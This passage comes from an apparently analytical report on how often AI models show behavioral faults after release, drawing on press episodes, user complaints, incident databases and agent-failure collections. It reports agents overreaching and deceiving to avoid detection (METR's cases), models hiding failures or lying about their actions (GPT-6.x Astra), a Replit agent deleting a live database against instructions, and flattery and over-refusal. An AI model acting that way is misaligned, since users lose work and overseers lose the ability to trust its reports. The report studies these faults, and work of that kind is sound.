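| Grok: "white genocide" | May 14, 2025 | May 14, 2025 | May 15–16, 2025 | By May 16, 2025 | 2 | Instructions |
| Grok: antisemitic posts | July 7, 2025 | July 8, 2025 | July 8, 2025 | July 8, 2025 | 3 | Instructions |
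| Grok 4: searches for Musk's views | Probably July 9, 2025 | By July 12, 2025 | By July 15, 2025 | By July 15, 2025 | 2 | Probably weights |
| Grok 4: surname | Probably July 9, 2025 | By July 15, 2025 | By July 15, 2025 | By July 15, 2025 | 1 | Probably weights |
| Grok: sexualized images | Late December 2025 | By early January 2026 | Unclear | Probably early 2026 | 4 | Filters or weights |

For Galactica, Bing, Gemini and the July posts, the "fixed" column gives the date the company withdrew or limited the product. Fixing the underlying problem took longer. The ignored sources, the "white genocide" replies and the antisemitic posts all involved Grok 3, so a base rate should count them as one model. The surname and the searches for Musk's views involved Grok 4.

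### Checking the companies' explanations

A company's short statement is usually the only account of what went wrong inside the company, and outsiders can seldom check it. Bing's chatbot was an exception. After the February uproar, Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin wrote that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The forum thread from India contradicted this, and Parakhin later conceded that the team had missed some cases (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). Microsoft's forum has since disappeared, and only an archived copy of the thread remains.

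xAI's published prompts should make its explanations much easier to check. For the two Grok 4 faults they did. Anyone could read the new lines, including one requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", and could ask Grok the same questions again.

The published prompts were less useful for investigating the antisemitic posts. Willison (2025) searched their history for the sentence about offending politically correct people and did not find it. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate this. Even an automatic copy might have missed the sentence if it recorded the prompts xAI meant to use and the old code added others afterward.

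This leaves two possible causes. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* and many observers suspected the instructions that xAI had published over the July 4 weekend, while the company blamed the old instructions. The timing favors xAI's explanation, because the worst replies came within hours of the July 7 update, when the published lines had already been in place for a day or more. Grok 4 also launched with permission to be politically incorrect, according to The Decoder, but the faults xAI acknowledged in it that week were different.

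On the other hand, xAI had an interest in blaming a software accident rather than a policy its owner had asked for. It also removed the politically incorrect line from Grok 3, which would have been unnecessary if the line had done no harm. Prompts of this kind do change what Grok writes. The Decoder reported that the New York Times asked Grok the same political questions as its instructions changed, and found that by July 11 its answers to more than half of them had moved to the right. xAI is probably right about what set off the posts on July 8, but the published lines may have made them worse. Either way, the episode's cause location is the instructions.

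Such checks may have become harder since then. In spring 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. xAI released the code and prompts of Grok Build, its programming tool, in a single upload with no record of earlier versions.

### Why popular consumer products dominate

All of these episodes involve a product that anyone could try for free or that the press was already watching. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The number of public complaints about a fault per day is roughly

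conversations per day × share with the fault × share of affected users who post about it

If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, and one affected user in 1,000 posts a screenshot, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day will produce about one screenshot a day. A chatbot with the same fault but only 100,000 conversations a day will produce about one every two years and nine months. Bing comes close to a natural experiment, because similar hostility drew a couple of forum posts during the Indian test and front-page coverage during the American preview, though the models may have differed.

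Visibility, as well as size, affects how many episodes are reported. ChatGPT's conversations are private unless someone shares them, while Grok's replies on X are public immediately, and Musk's fame and politics make them more newsworthy. Grok accounts for six of the ten episodes in the table, counting Gemini's two faults separately. Its high count partly reflects a real difference, since faulty instructions reached the public three times in five months despite promises of better review. But a company whose chatbot made similar remarks in private conversations, or to business customers bound by contract, would have fewer episodes on record.

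Expectations affect the coverage too. ChatGPT, released two weeks after Galactica, invented facts just as confidently but stayed online. Pineau maintained that Galactica had hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training data. Journalists also prefer shocking faults, such as a chatbot praising Hitler, to dull ones that mostly annoy programmers, such as a coding assistant forgetting its own reasoning. Serious episodes therefore probably make up a larger share of press-documented cases than of all faults.

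None of the ten episodes involves a Chinese developer, and none began after the start of 2026. They are prominent cases, not the result of a systematic search of the year's news, so they are not evidence that Google, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba had no problems in 2026. The list may be especially likely to miss problems with the Chinese companies' models. Many businesses run those models from downloaded weights, so a fault shows up in another company's product under another name, and complaints written in Chinese are less likely to reach English-language reporters.

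## User complaints and outside tests of changed behavior

Many complaints about AI models are vaguer than the ones that make the news. People write that a model has "got worse" or become lazy, often without a screenshot as evidence. Such complaints led Anthropic to real faults in Claude in August 2025 and in Claude Code in spring 2026. But people also complain when they first notice old weaknesses, or when they happen to get several bad answers in a row, which can occur because models pick their words partly at random.

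### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By July 2023, ChatGPT enthusiasts had been complaining for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse. A popular theory was that OpenAI had weakened the model to save computing costs, which the company denied. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more of the model's flaws because the novelty had worn off, but he also criticized OpenAI for changing its models without release notes.

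Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the complaint from outside OpenAI in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). OpenAI offered API customers snapshots of GPT-4 from March and June, so the researchers could ask both the same questions. The table gives most of their results from the revised version of the paper.

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
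| Counting "happy numbers", an arithmetic puzzle | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems | Code passed as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same code, extra text removed | Code passed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Questions that require several searches | Exact answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
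| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The results include losses, gains and changes that could be either. The June version resisted a well-known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) much better, giving direct answers 31% of the time, down from 78%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Whether GPT-4 got worse at programming depends on how its code is used. In June, it put formatting marks around its programs, which make code display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running if software executes the output directly. Without the marks, the June code was better than the March code, but a business's product that expected bare code would still have broken.

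The prime-number result caused the most argument. The first version of the paper tested only primes, and accuracy on them fell from about 97% to under 3%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither usually did the division needed to find out. Because the original test contained only primes, this change in the default guess looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

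Chen and colleagues then added composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. This seems to contradict the critique, since a model that nearly always guessed "prime" should score about 50% when half the numbers are composite. The likely explanation is that the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with any factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 67% of composites are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would get all the primes right and two thirds of the composites:

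(100% + 67%) ÷ 2 ≈ 84%

That equals the March score, which doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut. But Chen and colleagues observed that the March version handled numbers divisible by 2 or 5 correctly, and they saw it miscalculate whether 4,323 is divisible by 3. The March model may therefore have been better at spotting easy composite numbers without being much better at arithmetic.

Narayanan and Kapoor did reproduce one of the reported changes. When asked to think step by step, the June version of GPT-4 simply answered yes or no, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. This fits their main argument that capability and behavior are different. A model acquires its capabilities in the long and expensive first stage of training, which a developer doesn't repeat for an update. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. On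 this view, GPT-4 could still do what it had done in March, but people might need new prompts to get it to.

A change in GPT-4's behavior does not show that it lost ability. But the change can still be a problem for users, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, because a prompt that stops working causes them the same trouble whether or not the model lost ability. This report still leaves the 2023 complaints out of its count, because OpenAI denied the decline and neither study identified a correction that the company made in response.

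### Telling a change from chance

To show that a model's behavior has changed, an outside test has to find a larger difference between two versions than between repeated runs of the same version. Chen and colleagues checked this in their opinion survey and found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Random variation between runs therefore explains at most about a quarter of the difference.

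In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calls this kind of comparison a null test and argues that most studies of changed behavior lack the accompanying error analysis. If a study reports that bad answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, readers need to know how much the rate would differ between two runs of an unchanged model and how large a change the test could have missed.

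Kaplan's experiments show that a test can also miss a change because it lets the model reason before answering. He trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers to his test questions stayed the same until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share increased. He used small open models and caused the damage deliberately, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary update of ChatGPT. But it suggests that people using a fast setting could be right to complain even if a test at a slower setting found nothing.

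Outside tests of current products are still uncommon. Kaplan reviews a few, including one by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under an API name that OpenAI can redirect to newer versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Developers should explain results like this, since customers using the same API name may not know that anything has changed.

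### The "lazy" GPT-4

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 left tasks unfinished or wrongly responded that it couldn't do them. OpenAI (2023) replied on December 8 from ChatGPT's account on X that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier". It wrote that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional".

This puzzled people. In a follow-up reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI explained that it did not mean the model had changed itself. It said responses to only some kinds of prompt might have become worse, and customers and employees could take a long time to notice. The company also wrote that training chat models is "not a clean industrial process", according to CIO Dive. Two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ in style and in how often they refuse.

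Some users suggested that the model may have learned from human writing that people slow down for the holidays. A developer named Rob Lynch reported that it wrote shorter answers when told the month was December than when told it was May. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, described this theory as one possibility alongside an unexplained glitch. OpenAI did not adopt the theory, and the complaint could be valid even if the theory is wrong.

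On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI said in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) that the model completed tasks such as writing code more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". Altman wrote on February 4 that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy. The episode passes the three tests at level 2, and the cause was probably in the weights, since OpenAI replaced the model. If the fault arrived with the November 11 update, it lasted 75 days for API customers and about 85 for people using ChatGPT, but it could be older. OpenAI never published how often GPT-4 left work unfinished, so outsiders can't tell how much the new version helped.

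Users were right that the model was leaving work undone, but many wrongly believed that OpenAI had changed it in December.

### Three waves in 2026

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to all users in the second week of July 2026, and users soon complained of reduced reasoning. The company had a motive to economize because traffic had reached about twice its previous peak, according to an OpenAI statement relayed in IT之家's *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Tibo Sottiaux of the Codex team said that a new optimization in how OpenAI ran the model saved enough computing power to give subscribers about 10% more use.

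Some optimizations of this kind do the same calculation faster, but others do a slightly less exact one, which can change the model's answers. OpenAI confirmed the optimization but did not say which kind it was, and the changes IT之家 lists don't include a cut in reasoning. The suspicion is still reasonable, because OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time in January without announcing it at the time. The August update to GPT-5.6 Sol, which concerned factual reliability, left the complaint unresolved.

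OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, but most paying ChatGPT subscribers could not use it that day, and Altman apologized for a "messy" rollout, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026). By September 15, praise for the model had turned to complaints, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026). Users believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. Chinese-speaking users seemed to be the most affected, while people elsewhere mostly had trouble connecting.

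OpenAI released a new version of its ChatGPT and Codex app that day. Some users found that it helped a little, and 快科技 presented it as the start of a repair. But the site quoted no statement from OpenAI, so the link between the update and the complaints is the site's own inference. A switch of models can also have an innocent explanation. ChatGPT moves people to a smaller model when they use up their allowance, and someone who buys access through a reseller may get a cheaper model that OpenAI didn't choose.

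Users tried to check for themselves with a web page that gave them three random challenges to put to GPT-6 Astra and analyzed the answers they pasted back. Language models are bad at being random. When asked for random numbers, each model tends to favor its own patterns, which can serve as a fingerprint. This method is sensible, and better than asking a model for its name, but the results are hard to interpret without an error rate. If the page misidentified the model 2% of the time and 5,000 people tried it, 100 of them would get false proof that OpenAI had cheated them, and they would be the most likely to post about it. This wave of complaints is also unresolved.

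GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, and early users reported stalled work and hidden failures. Hidden failures are worse than stalling, which is easy to see, because a person may rely on work that the model never completed. They also resemble GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own actions, which had led OpenAI to cancel that model two months earlier. If the reports are right, the fault is at least level 2, and could be level 3 in an agent that handles money or important files. The reports remain unresolved because they were less than three weeks old in early December 2026, too recent to establish how often the problems recur.

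Complaints are a poor way to measure hidden failures because users can complain only about what they notice. A model that conceals its mistakes well may get fewer complaints than one that makes the same mistakes openly.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

In June 2026, users of Claude Fable 5 discovered safeguards that Anthropic had built into the model without making them visible. Anthropic had intended the behavior, but to users it looked like any other fault found after release.

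A developer can have a good reason to hide a safeguard, since a visible one helps an attacker learn what triggers it. But if a hidden safeguard makes a model give a chemistry teacher a less detailed answer than it could have given, the teacher can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, misinterpreted the question or was restricted by a safeguard. A researcher who tests the model has the same problem, and may record the safeguard's effect as a weakness in the model.

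The main count should leave out Fable 5's safeguards. Intention isn't part of the three tests, but the definition of a behavioral problem requires a fault, and these safeguards work as their developer planned. They resemble OpenAI's deliberate cut to GPT-5.2's standard thinking time, which the company kept in place.

The upper estimate can include them at level 2 if the concealment is treated as the fault and making the safeguards visible as the fix. A safeguard that also blocked harmless requests by accident would instead be an ordinary fault, like the excess caution Google admitted in Gemini, and it would count if the developer corrected it.

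### What a wave of complaints is worth

| Complaint | Developer's response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 declining, mid-2023 | OpenAI denied weakening it | Unresolved; behavior had changed, lost ability not shown |
| GPT-4 "lazy", late 2023 | OpenAI acknowledged it and released a new version | Confirmed |
| Claude worse, August 2025 | Anthropic found three bugs | Confirmed |
| Codex worse, autumn 2025 | OpenAI found several small problems | Partly confirmed |
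| Claude Code worse, spring 2026 | Anthropic found three causes | Confirmed |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguards, June 2026 | Anthropic had intended them | Behavior confirmed; upper estimate only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning less, July 2026 | OpenAI confirmed an optimization, not a cut in reasoning | Unresolved |
| GPT-6 Astra weaker or rerouted, September 2026 | App update, no stated cause | Unresolved |
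| GPT-6.2 Astra stalling and hiding failures, November 2026 | None established | Unresolved |

Excluding Fable 5, developers at least partly confirmed four of the eight waves of complaints. The share with a real fault behind them could be anywhere from half to all of these eight. It is probably lower among all complaints that a model has got worse, because these eight are well known, and a wave that faded after a week without an explanation is much less likely to be remembered.

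The lack of refuted waves of complaints is also weaker evidence than it looks, because complaints are hard to refute. To rule out a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 conversations without the fault, and those conversations would have to resemble the ones in which users had trouble. A developer that finds no fault also has little reason to publish that result.

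How much a complaint reveals depends on how often people make the same complaint about a healthy model. 快科技 observed that grumbling about lost intelligence follows nearly every major release within days. Suppose that 30% of new models have a real fault, and that general grumbling follows 95% of the faulty launches and 80% of the others. Hearing it then raises the chance of a fault only from 30% to about 34%. A specific complaint, such as Thai characters in English answers, is rarer. If it follows half of the launches with a fault and 5% of the rest, it raises the chance to about 81%. (All these figures are invented.)

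Only confirmed complaints should therefore add episodes to the main count, with the unresolved ones held for the upper estimate.

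## What incident databases can and cannot count

Several organizations collect reports of harm involving AI and publish them as searchable databases, the largest of which has about 17,000 entries. An entry usually represents a harmful event, whatever its cause, so counting entries does not give the number of released models that turned out to have faults, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

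### How four databases collect their entries

Members of the public and experts submit news articles and other reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors combine reports about the same event into one numbered incident. In September 2024 the database had over 750 incidents drawn from more than 3,000 reports, about four per incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

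*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported that the database's incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. The database had more than doubled in under two years. Atherton, one of its editors, listed 101 new incidents for August to October 2025 and 108 for November 2025 to January 2026. The batch for May to July 2026 had 148. TechRound (2026) reported a total of 346 for all of 2025, from a count by the news site Cybernews.

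This growth reflects the editors' work as well as the amount of harm. Fifteen of the 148 newest entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and then searched older local news coverage. A few entries in the same batch are dated as early as 2020.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automatic monitor that uses software to gather news articles, group those about the same event and label each group. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which involve potential harm. In mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards together.

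Many entries in incident databases have nothing to do with faults in released models. The OECD monitor classifies news about funding for AI-enabled weapons as a hazard, with an AI-generated explanation that the weapons could plausibly injure people. Another entry is about a study in which AI agents in a simulation invented their own shorthand. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention.

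Like AIID, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on human editors, but it also covers disputes and ordinary algorithms. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) reports that AIAAIC lists more than 2,000 incidents.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to relabel 1,600 of AIID's incidents by cause, type of risk and severity. It collects no reports of its own, so adding the databases' totals together would count many events more than once. For example, AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor each have an entry for Air Canada's chatbot, which told a grieving customer about a refund the airline didn't offer.

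### How few entries name a frontier model or a fix

Of the 148 incident titles AIID added between May and July 2026, 23 (16%) name a leading chatbot or model, or a leading developer's models. The table sorts these 23 by what the title describes.

| What the title describes | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone using or tricking a model to deceive, steal or harm | 10 | Phishing sites built with Gemini |
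| False or harmful answers | 9 | Grok calling a real video a deepfake |
| Models breaking limits during evaluations | 2 | Claude Mythos Preview posting details of a security exploit on public websites |
| People mishandling data or authorship | 2 | A newspaper article written with undisclosed help from Copilot |

Misuse and malfunction are hard to separate. A chatbot that helps someone plan a stabbing may also be faulty, since its developer trained it to refuse such requests. Incident titles are too short to show whether the model should have refused or would do the same thing again.

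Only three of the 148 titles name a model version (GPT-4o in two, Claude Mythos Preview in one). An entry about "ChatGPT" can't be counted against a particular model until someone works out which model the person was using. The underlying news articles sometimes include this, but many journalists don't know it.

None of the 23 titles mentions a fix. The clearest repair in the whole batch is a recall of Zoox's driverless cars after one drove into smoke. The AI Incident Database has a separate type of entry for an organization's response, which covers how it contained the harm, repaired the system and prevented a repeat. One of its examples is a Facebook report on removing accounts used to manipulate people, which described the first two steps but not the third.

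Database entries also usually omit the cause of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that they seldom include sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning or activity logs.

Ezell and colleagues also describe a fix that an incident database would probably miss. In September 2024, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet never to dismiss news from after its training as unverified or rumor. Ezell and colleagues suggest that Claude had been confusing people who asked about recent events. If so, the fault was level 2 at most, and it caused no injury or lawsuit for a journalist to report.

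The mix of entries has also shifted toward misuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that, in the tracker's data, the share of incidents that someone caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to weak or unreliable systems fell. Image, voice and video generators now account for about half of all reported incidents. Cybernews found a similar pattern for 2025, when 179 of the 346 cases involved deepfakes. The number of malfunctions can rise even as their share falls. For example, if malfunctions rise from 40 to 60 while all incidents rise from 100 to 300, their share halves.

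### How reliably people and models rate severity

The tracker's severity ratings come from language models, so their accuracy matters to anyone picking out serious cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and independently labeled each incident. They then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels, which the initiative compared with the labels from eight models.

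The test measured agreement on severity using quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Larger disagreements count more, so a rating of 1 against a rating of 4 counts nine times as much as 1 against 2.

Agreement between the two reviewers' severity ratings, measured by kappa, was only 0.31. This may be partly because most incidents cause no harm in most of the categories. When nearly every rating is "negligible", reviewers would often agree by chance, and kappa adjusts for that. But the score also means that severity is partly a matter of judgment, even for two people reading the same reports.

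Several models matched the consensus on severity at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other. But the reviewers had not agreed closely, and a consensus reached by discussion is easier to match than one person's ratings because it contains fewer individual quirks. On legal risk levels under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the initiative clarified its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 equaled or beat the reviewers' agreement on all five sets of labels. However, the initiative had developed the new instructions on the same 10 incidents and plans to check them on others.

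*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from earlier spot-checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. On the tracker's scale, one point can be the difference between an injury and a death.

### The MIT scale and the four levels

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. Each category has five levels: Negligible, Minor, Substantial, Severe and Catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, a research group, published definitions of these levels for a survey of experts. The table applies these definitions to some invented cases and compares them with the four levels used here.

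| Case | Level here | MIT level |
|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant wastes a day of someone's work | 2 | Negligible |
| A model repeatedly gives dangerous medical advice, but nobody follows it | 3 | Negligible |
| One person follows the advice and is seriously injured | 4 | Minor |
| One person follows the advice and dies | 4 | Substantial |
| Two hundred people die | 4 | Severe |

The MIT scale extends to disasters that kill more than a million people, so most of the harm that chatbots have caused so far falls in its lower levels. It also rates the harm that happened, whereas level 3 is based on what could plausibly have happened. A search of the tracker for "severe" incidents would miss the flattering version of GPT-4o and any fault known to have killed a few people.

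An older scale on the AI Incident Database site is closer to the one used here because it includes near misses. Its "moderate" level covers both people who were injured and people who nearly were, so the scale can't separate level 3 from level 4 either.

### Newer collections of agent failures

Three newer collections focus on agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) drew on 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidate events. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a supporting quotation. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the check doesn't measure independent agreement.

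| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that a researcher or company disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures without an attacker are the closest match to behavioral problems. They include agents that ran destructive commands or published things they hadn't been asked to publish. But only 38 involved generative AI that took the action itself. Most of the others involved robots and driverless vehicles.

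The results also depend on where the records come from. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved actual harm. That share rises to 31% without the largest source, a security researcher's website, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, state that none of their counts estimates how often agents fail.

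The evaluation group METR keeps a shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which had 44 cases by June 2026. In each case, an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. METR scores the cases for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid being caught). Each score has four tiers based on the oversight needed to stop or detect the behavior. A language model then ranks the cases within each tier.

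Twenty-five cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's steps could have fooled a user who looked more closely. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs in any of the cases, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

Few of METR's cases would pass the three tests for a problem found after release. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models. Behavior disclosed at launch doesn't count. Three more cases come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic has more cases than OpenAI mostly because it chose to publish more.

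The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected 698 incidents from posts on X. Posts are more likely than system cards to concern products the public was using, and they can appear on the day something goes wrong. But a post is one person's account, often without the full conversation, and a single fault in a popular agent can produce dozens of posts. The 698 incidents are best treated as leads to possible episodes, much like the complaints that preceded Anthropic's postmortems.

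### How often the records include a response

Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses to incidents in a paper first released in March 2026 and later revised. They took 9,705 entries (1,200 from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor) and used one news article for each. A language model extracted the responses described in each article and sorted them by type. It found no response in 2,803 articles, and a formatting error removed nine more, leaving 6,893.

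Of the entries with a reported response, 19.5% to 25.2%, depending on the database, listed a restriction, such as a company disabling a feature, withdrawing a system or rolling it back. Legal or regulatory action was more common, at 33.5% to 44.6%. Of all 9,705 entries in the three databases combined, somewhere between 14% and 18% listed a restriction.

The study's figure is not the share of incidents that led to a fix, because a restriction can be a pause in one country, and retraining a model is classed as a different type of response. The study also counts promises without checking whether companies kept them. It does not focus on frontier models, and its entries range from facial recognition to videos on YouTube Kids.

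Some labels refer to the wrong product. One AIID entry covers ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. The entry has a restriction label because the article about the claim also mentioned that Apple had suspended its AI news summaries in Britain. The article reported a relevant change to ChatGPT, which had begun to search for current news, but the label was not based on that change.

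The true share of incidents followed by a fix could be higher than the study's figures suggest, because companies make many repairs without announcing them. Popchanovska and colleagues call these "closed-door patch and remediation cycles" and warn that they can't count them from their data. A change to a filter, unlike a lawsuit, may leave no public record.

### Failures that set off no alarm

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, August 2026) examines how often AI systems fail without triggering any alert. Of its 50 cases, 36 come from court documents, company postmortems and other public records. Nineteen of those 36 (53%) were silent, meaning people discovered them through an audit, a manual review or complaints. Bajaj constructed the other 14 cases as composites of anonymized failure patterns in businesses.

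The 53% is based on only 36 cases, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 68%. They are not a random sample, because failures that reach a court or a regulator tend to be serious, and silent failures that nobody discovered could not be included. Five of the 19 silent cases were failures of the testing system itself, which count as silent by definition in the study. Without those five, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

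Bajaj reports that adding the composites gives 52% and treats this as evidence that the result is robust. The evidence is very weak, because the same person constructed the composites and decided which cases were silent. A second expert agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure in all 20 cases they both labeled, but that exercise didn't test the silent label.

Several cases also involve systems very unlike frontier models. The best known is Horizon, accounting software that the British Post Office began using in 1999. Its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people.

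The dataset is still a useful warning about what automated monitoring misses. By its definition, GPT-4o's flattery was a silent failure because users noticed it before any alarm went off. The problem with the o4-mini snapshot wasn't silent, because OpenAI's monitoring caught the rise in content flags. But the 53% figure can't be used to adjust incident counts for faults that stay hidden.

### Why incidents divided by models is not a base rate

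Suppose someone tracks the number of incidents each year per model launched that year. In the invented example below, developers get better at avoiding serious faults while the number of people using their models triples.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models launched | 20 | 20 |
| Models with a serious fault (one each) | 6 | 3 |
| Incidents per fault | 2 | 6 |
| Incidents due to faults | 12 | 18 |
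| Incidents due to misuse | 28 | 84 |
| All incidents | 40 | 102 |
| Incidents per model | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| True base rate | 30% | 15% |

If the number of users triples, incidents per model can rise by 155% even while the share of models with a serious fault falls by half, because the harm from each fault triples and so does misuse. Incidents per model can also exceed one, so it isn't a percentage of models.

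AIID's editors merge reports of the same event into one incident, but one fault that harms ten people on ten different days can still produce ten incidents. Two of AIID's newest entries concern different people whom GPT-4o allegedly harmed in 2025, and Adam Raine's death has its own entry. All three could belong to one episode of flattery by the model.

Excluding misuse, grouping incidents by fault and identifying the model involved in each would give a better count of faulty models. In the example, that count would be 6 in the first year and 3 in the second, provided every fault had harmed someone and been reported. The database would still omit faults that developers fixed before anyone was hurt.

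Delays in adding incidents also distort the comparison. AIID added its two newest GPT-4o entries between May and July 2026, about a year or more after the events. Models launched in 2026 will therefore look safer at first than they will once editors have added their incidents.

### Missed episodes and evidence of harm

The databases are more useful for finding individual cases. None of the press-documented episodes described earlier began after the start of 2026, but AIID has several later candidates. In March 2026, Grok reportedly labeled a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a deepfake. Two days later, according to another entry, Gemini and Grok both attributed a real photograph of a graveyard in Iran to an unrelated disaster. If Grok made such errors repeatedly and xAI then corrected the problem, the case would be a level 2 episode or worse. Until someone finds evidence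 of a correction, it belongs with the unresolved complaints.

Other entries can help test whether a fix worked. X probably restricted Grok's sexualized images of real people in early 2026, but AIID has an entry dated April 15 about a Pennsylvania man who allegedly used Grok to create child sexual abuse material. That may be the date of the criminal charge rather than of the images, so the entry doesn't prove that the fault persisted, but it is a reason to recheck the fix date. Comparing the databases with other lists can also give a rough idea of how many episodes all of them missed.

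The databases' other main contribution is evidence of harm, which developers' release notes and postmortems rarely include. One of the two GPT-4o entries, dated March 28, 2025, concerns a California man whose delusions the model allegedly reinforced before he attempted suicide. The other, dated July 13, concerns a Florida pastor whom it allegedly discouraged from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism. Both dates fall between the March update and GPT-4o's replacement in August, but outside the few days in April when the most flattering version was live.

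These cases therefore support a level 4 rating only if the episode covers the whole period. They remain allegations, and the delusions that led to a crisis on March 28 may have begun before the March 27 update.

In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything, according to Kumar and colleagues. Claude Code's lost reasoning in spring 2026 came close to level 3 because it risked a similar loss. The Replit failure is harder to count against a released model, because Replit builds its agent on other companies' models and the fault could lie in Replit's software or the underlying model.

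## Developers' own measurements before and after release

Press reports, complaints and incident databases nearly all depend on someone outside the company noticing a fault. Developers can look for faults more directly because they hold users' conversations and can check large samples of them. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for making such checks before launch as well as after. The method, deployment simulation, estimates how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI described it in a post, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and in a longer paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

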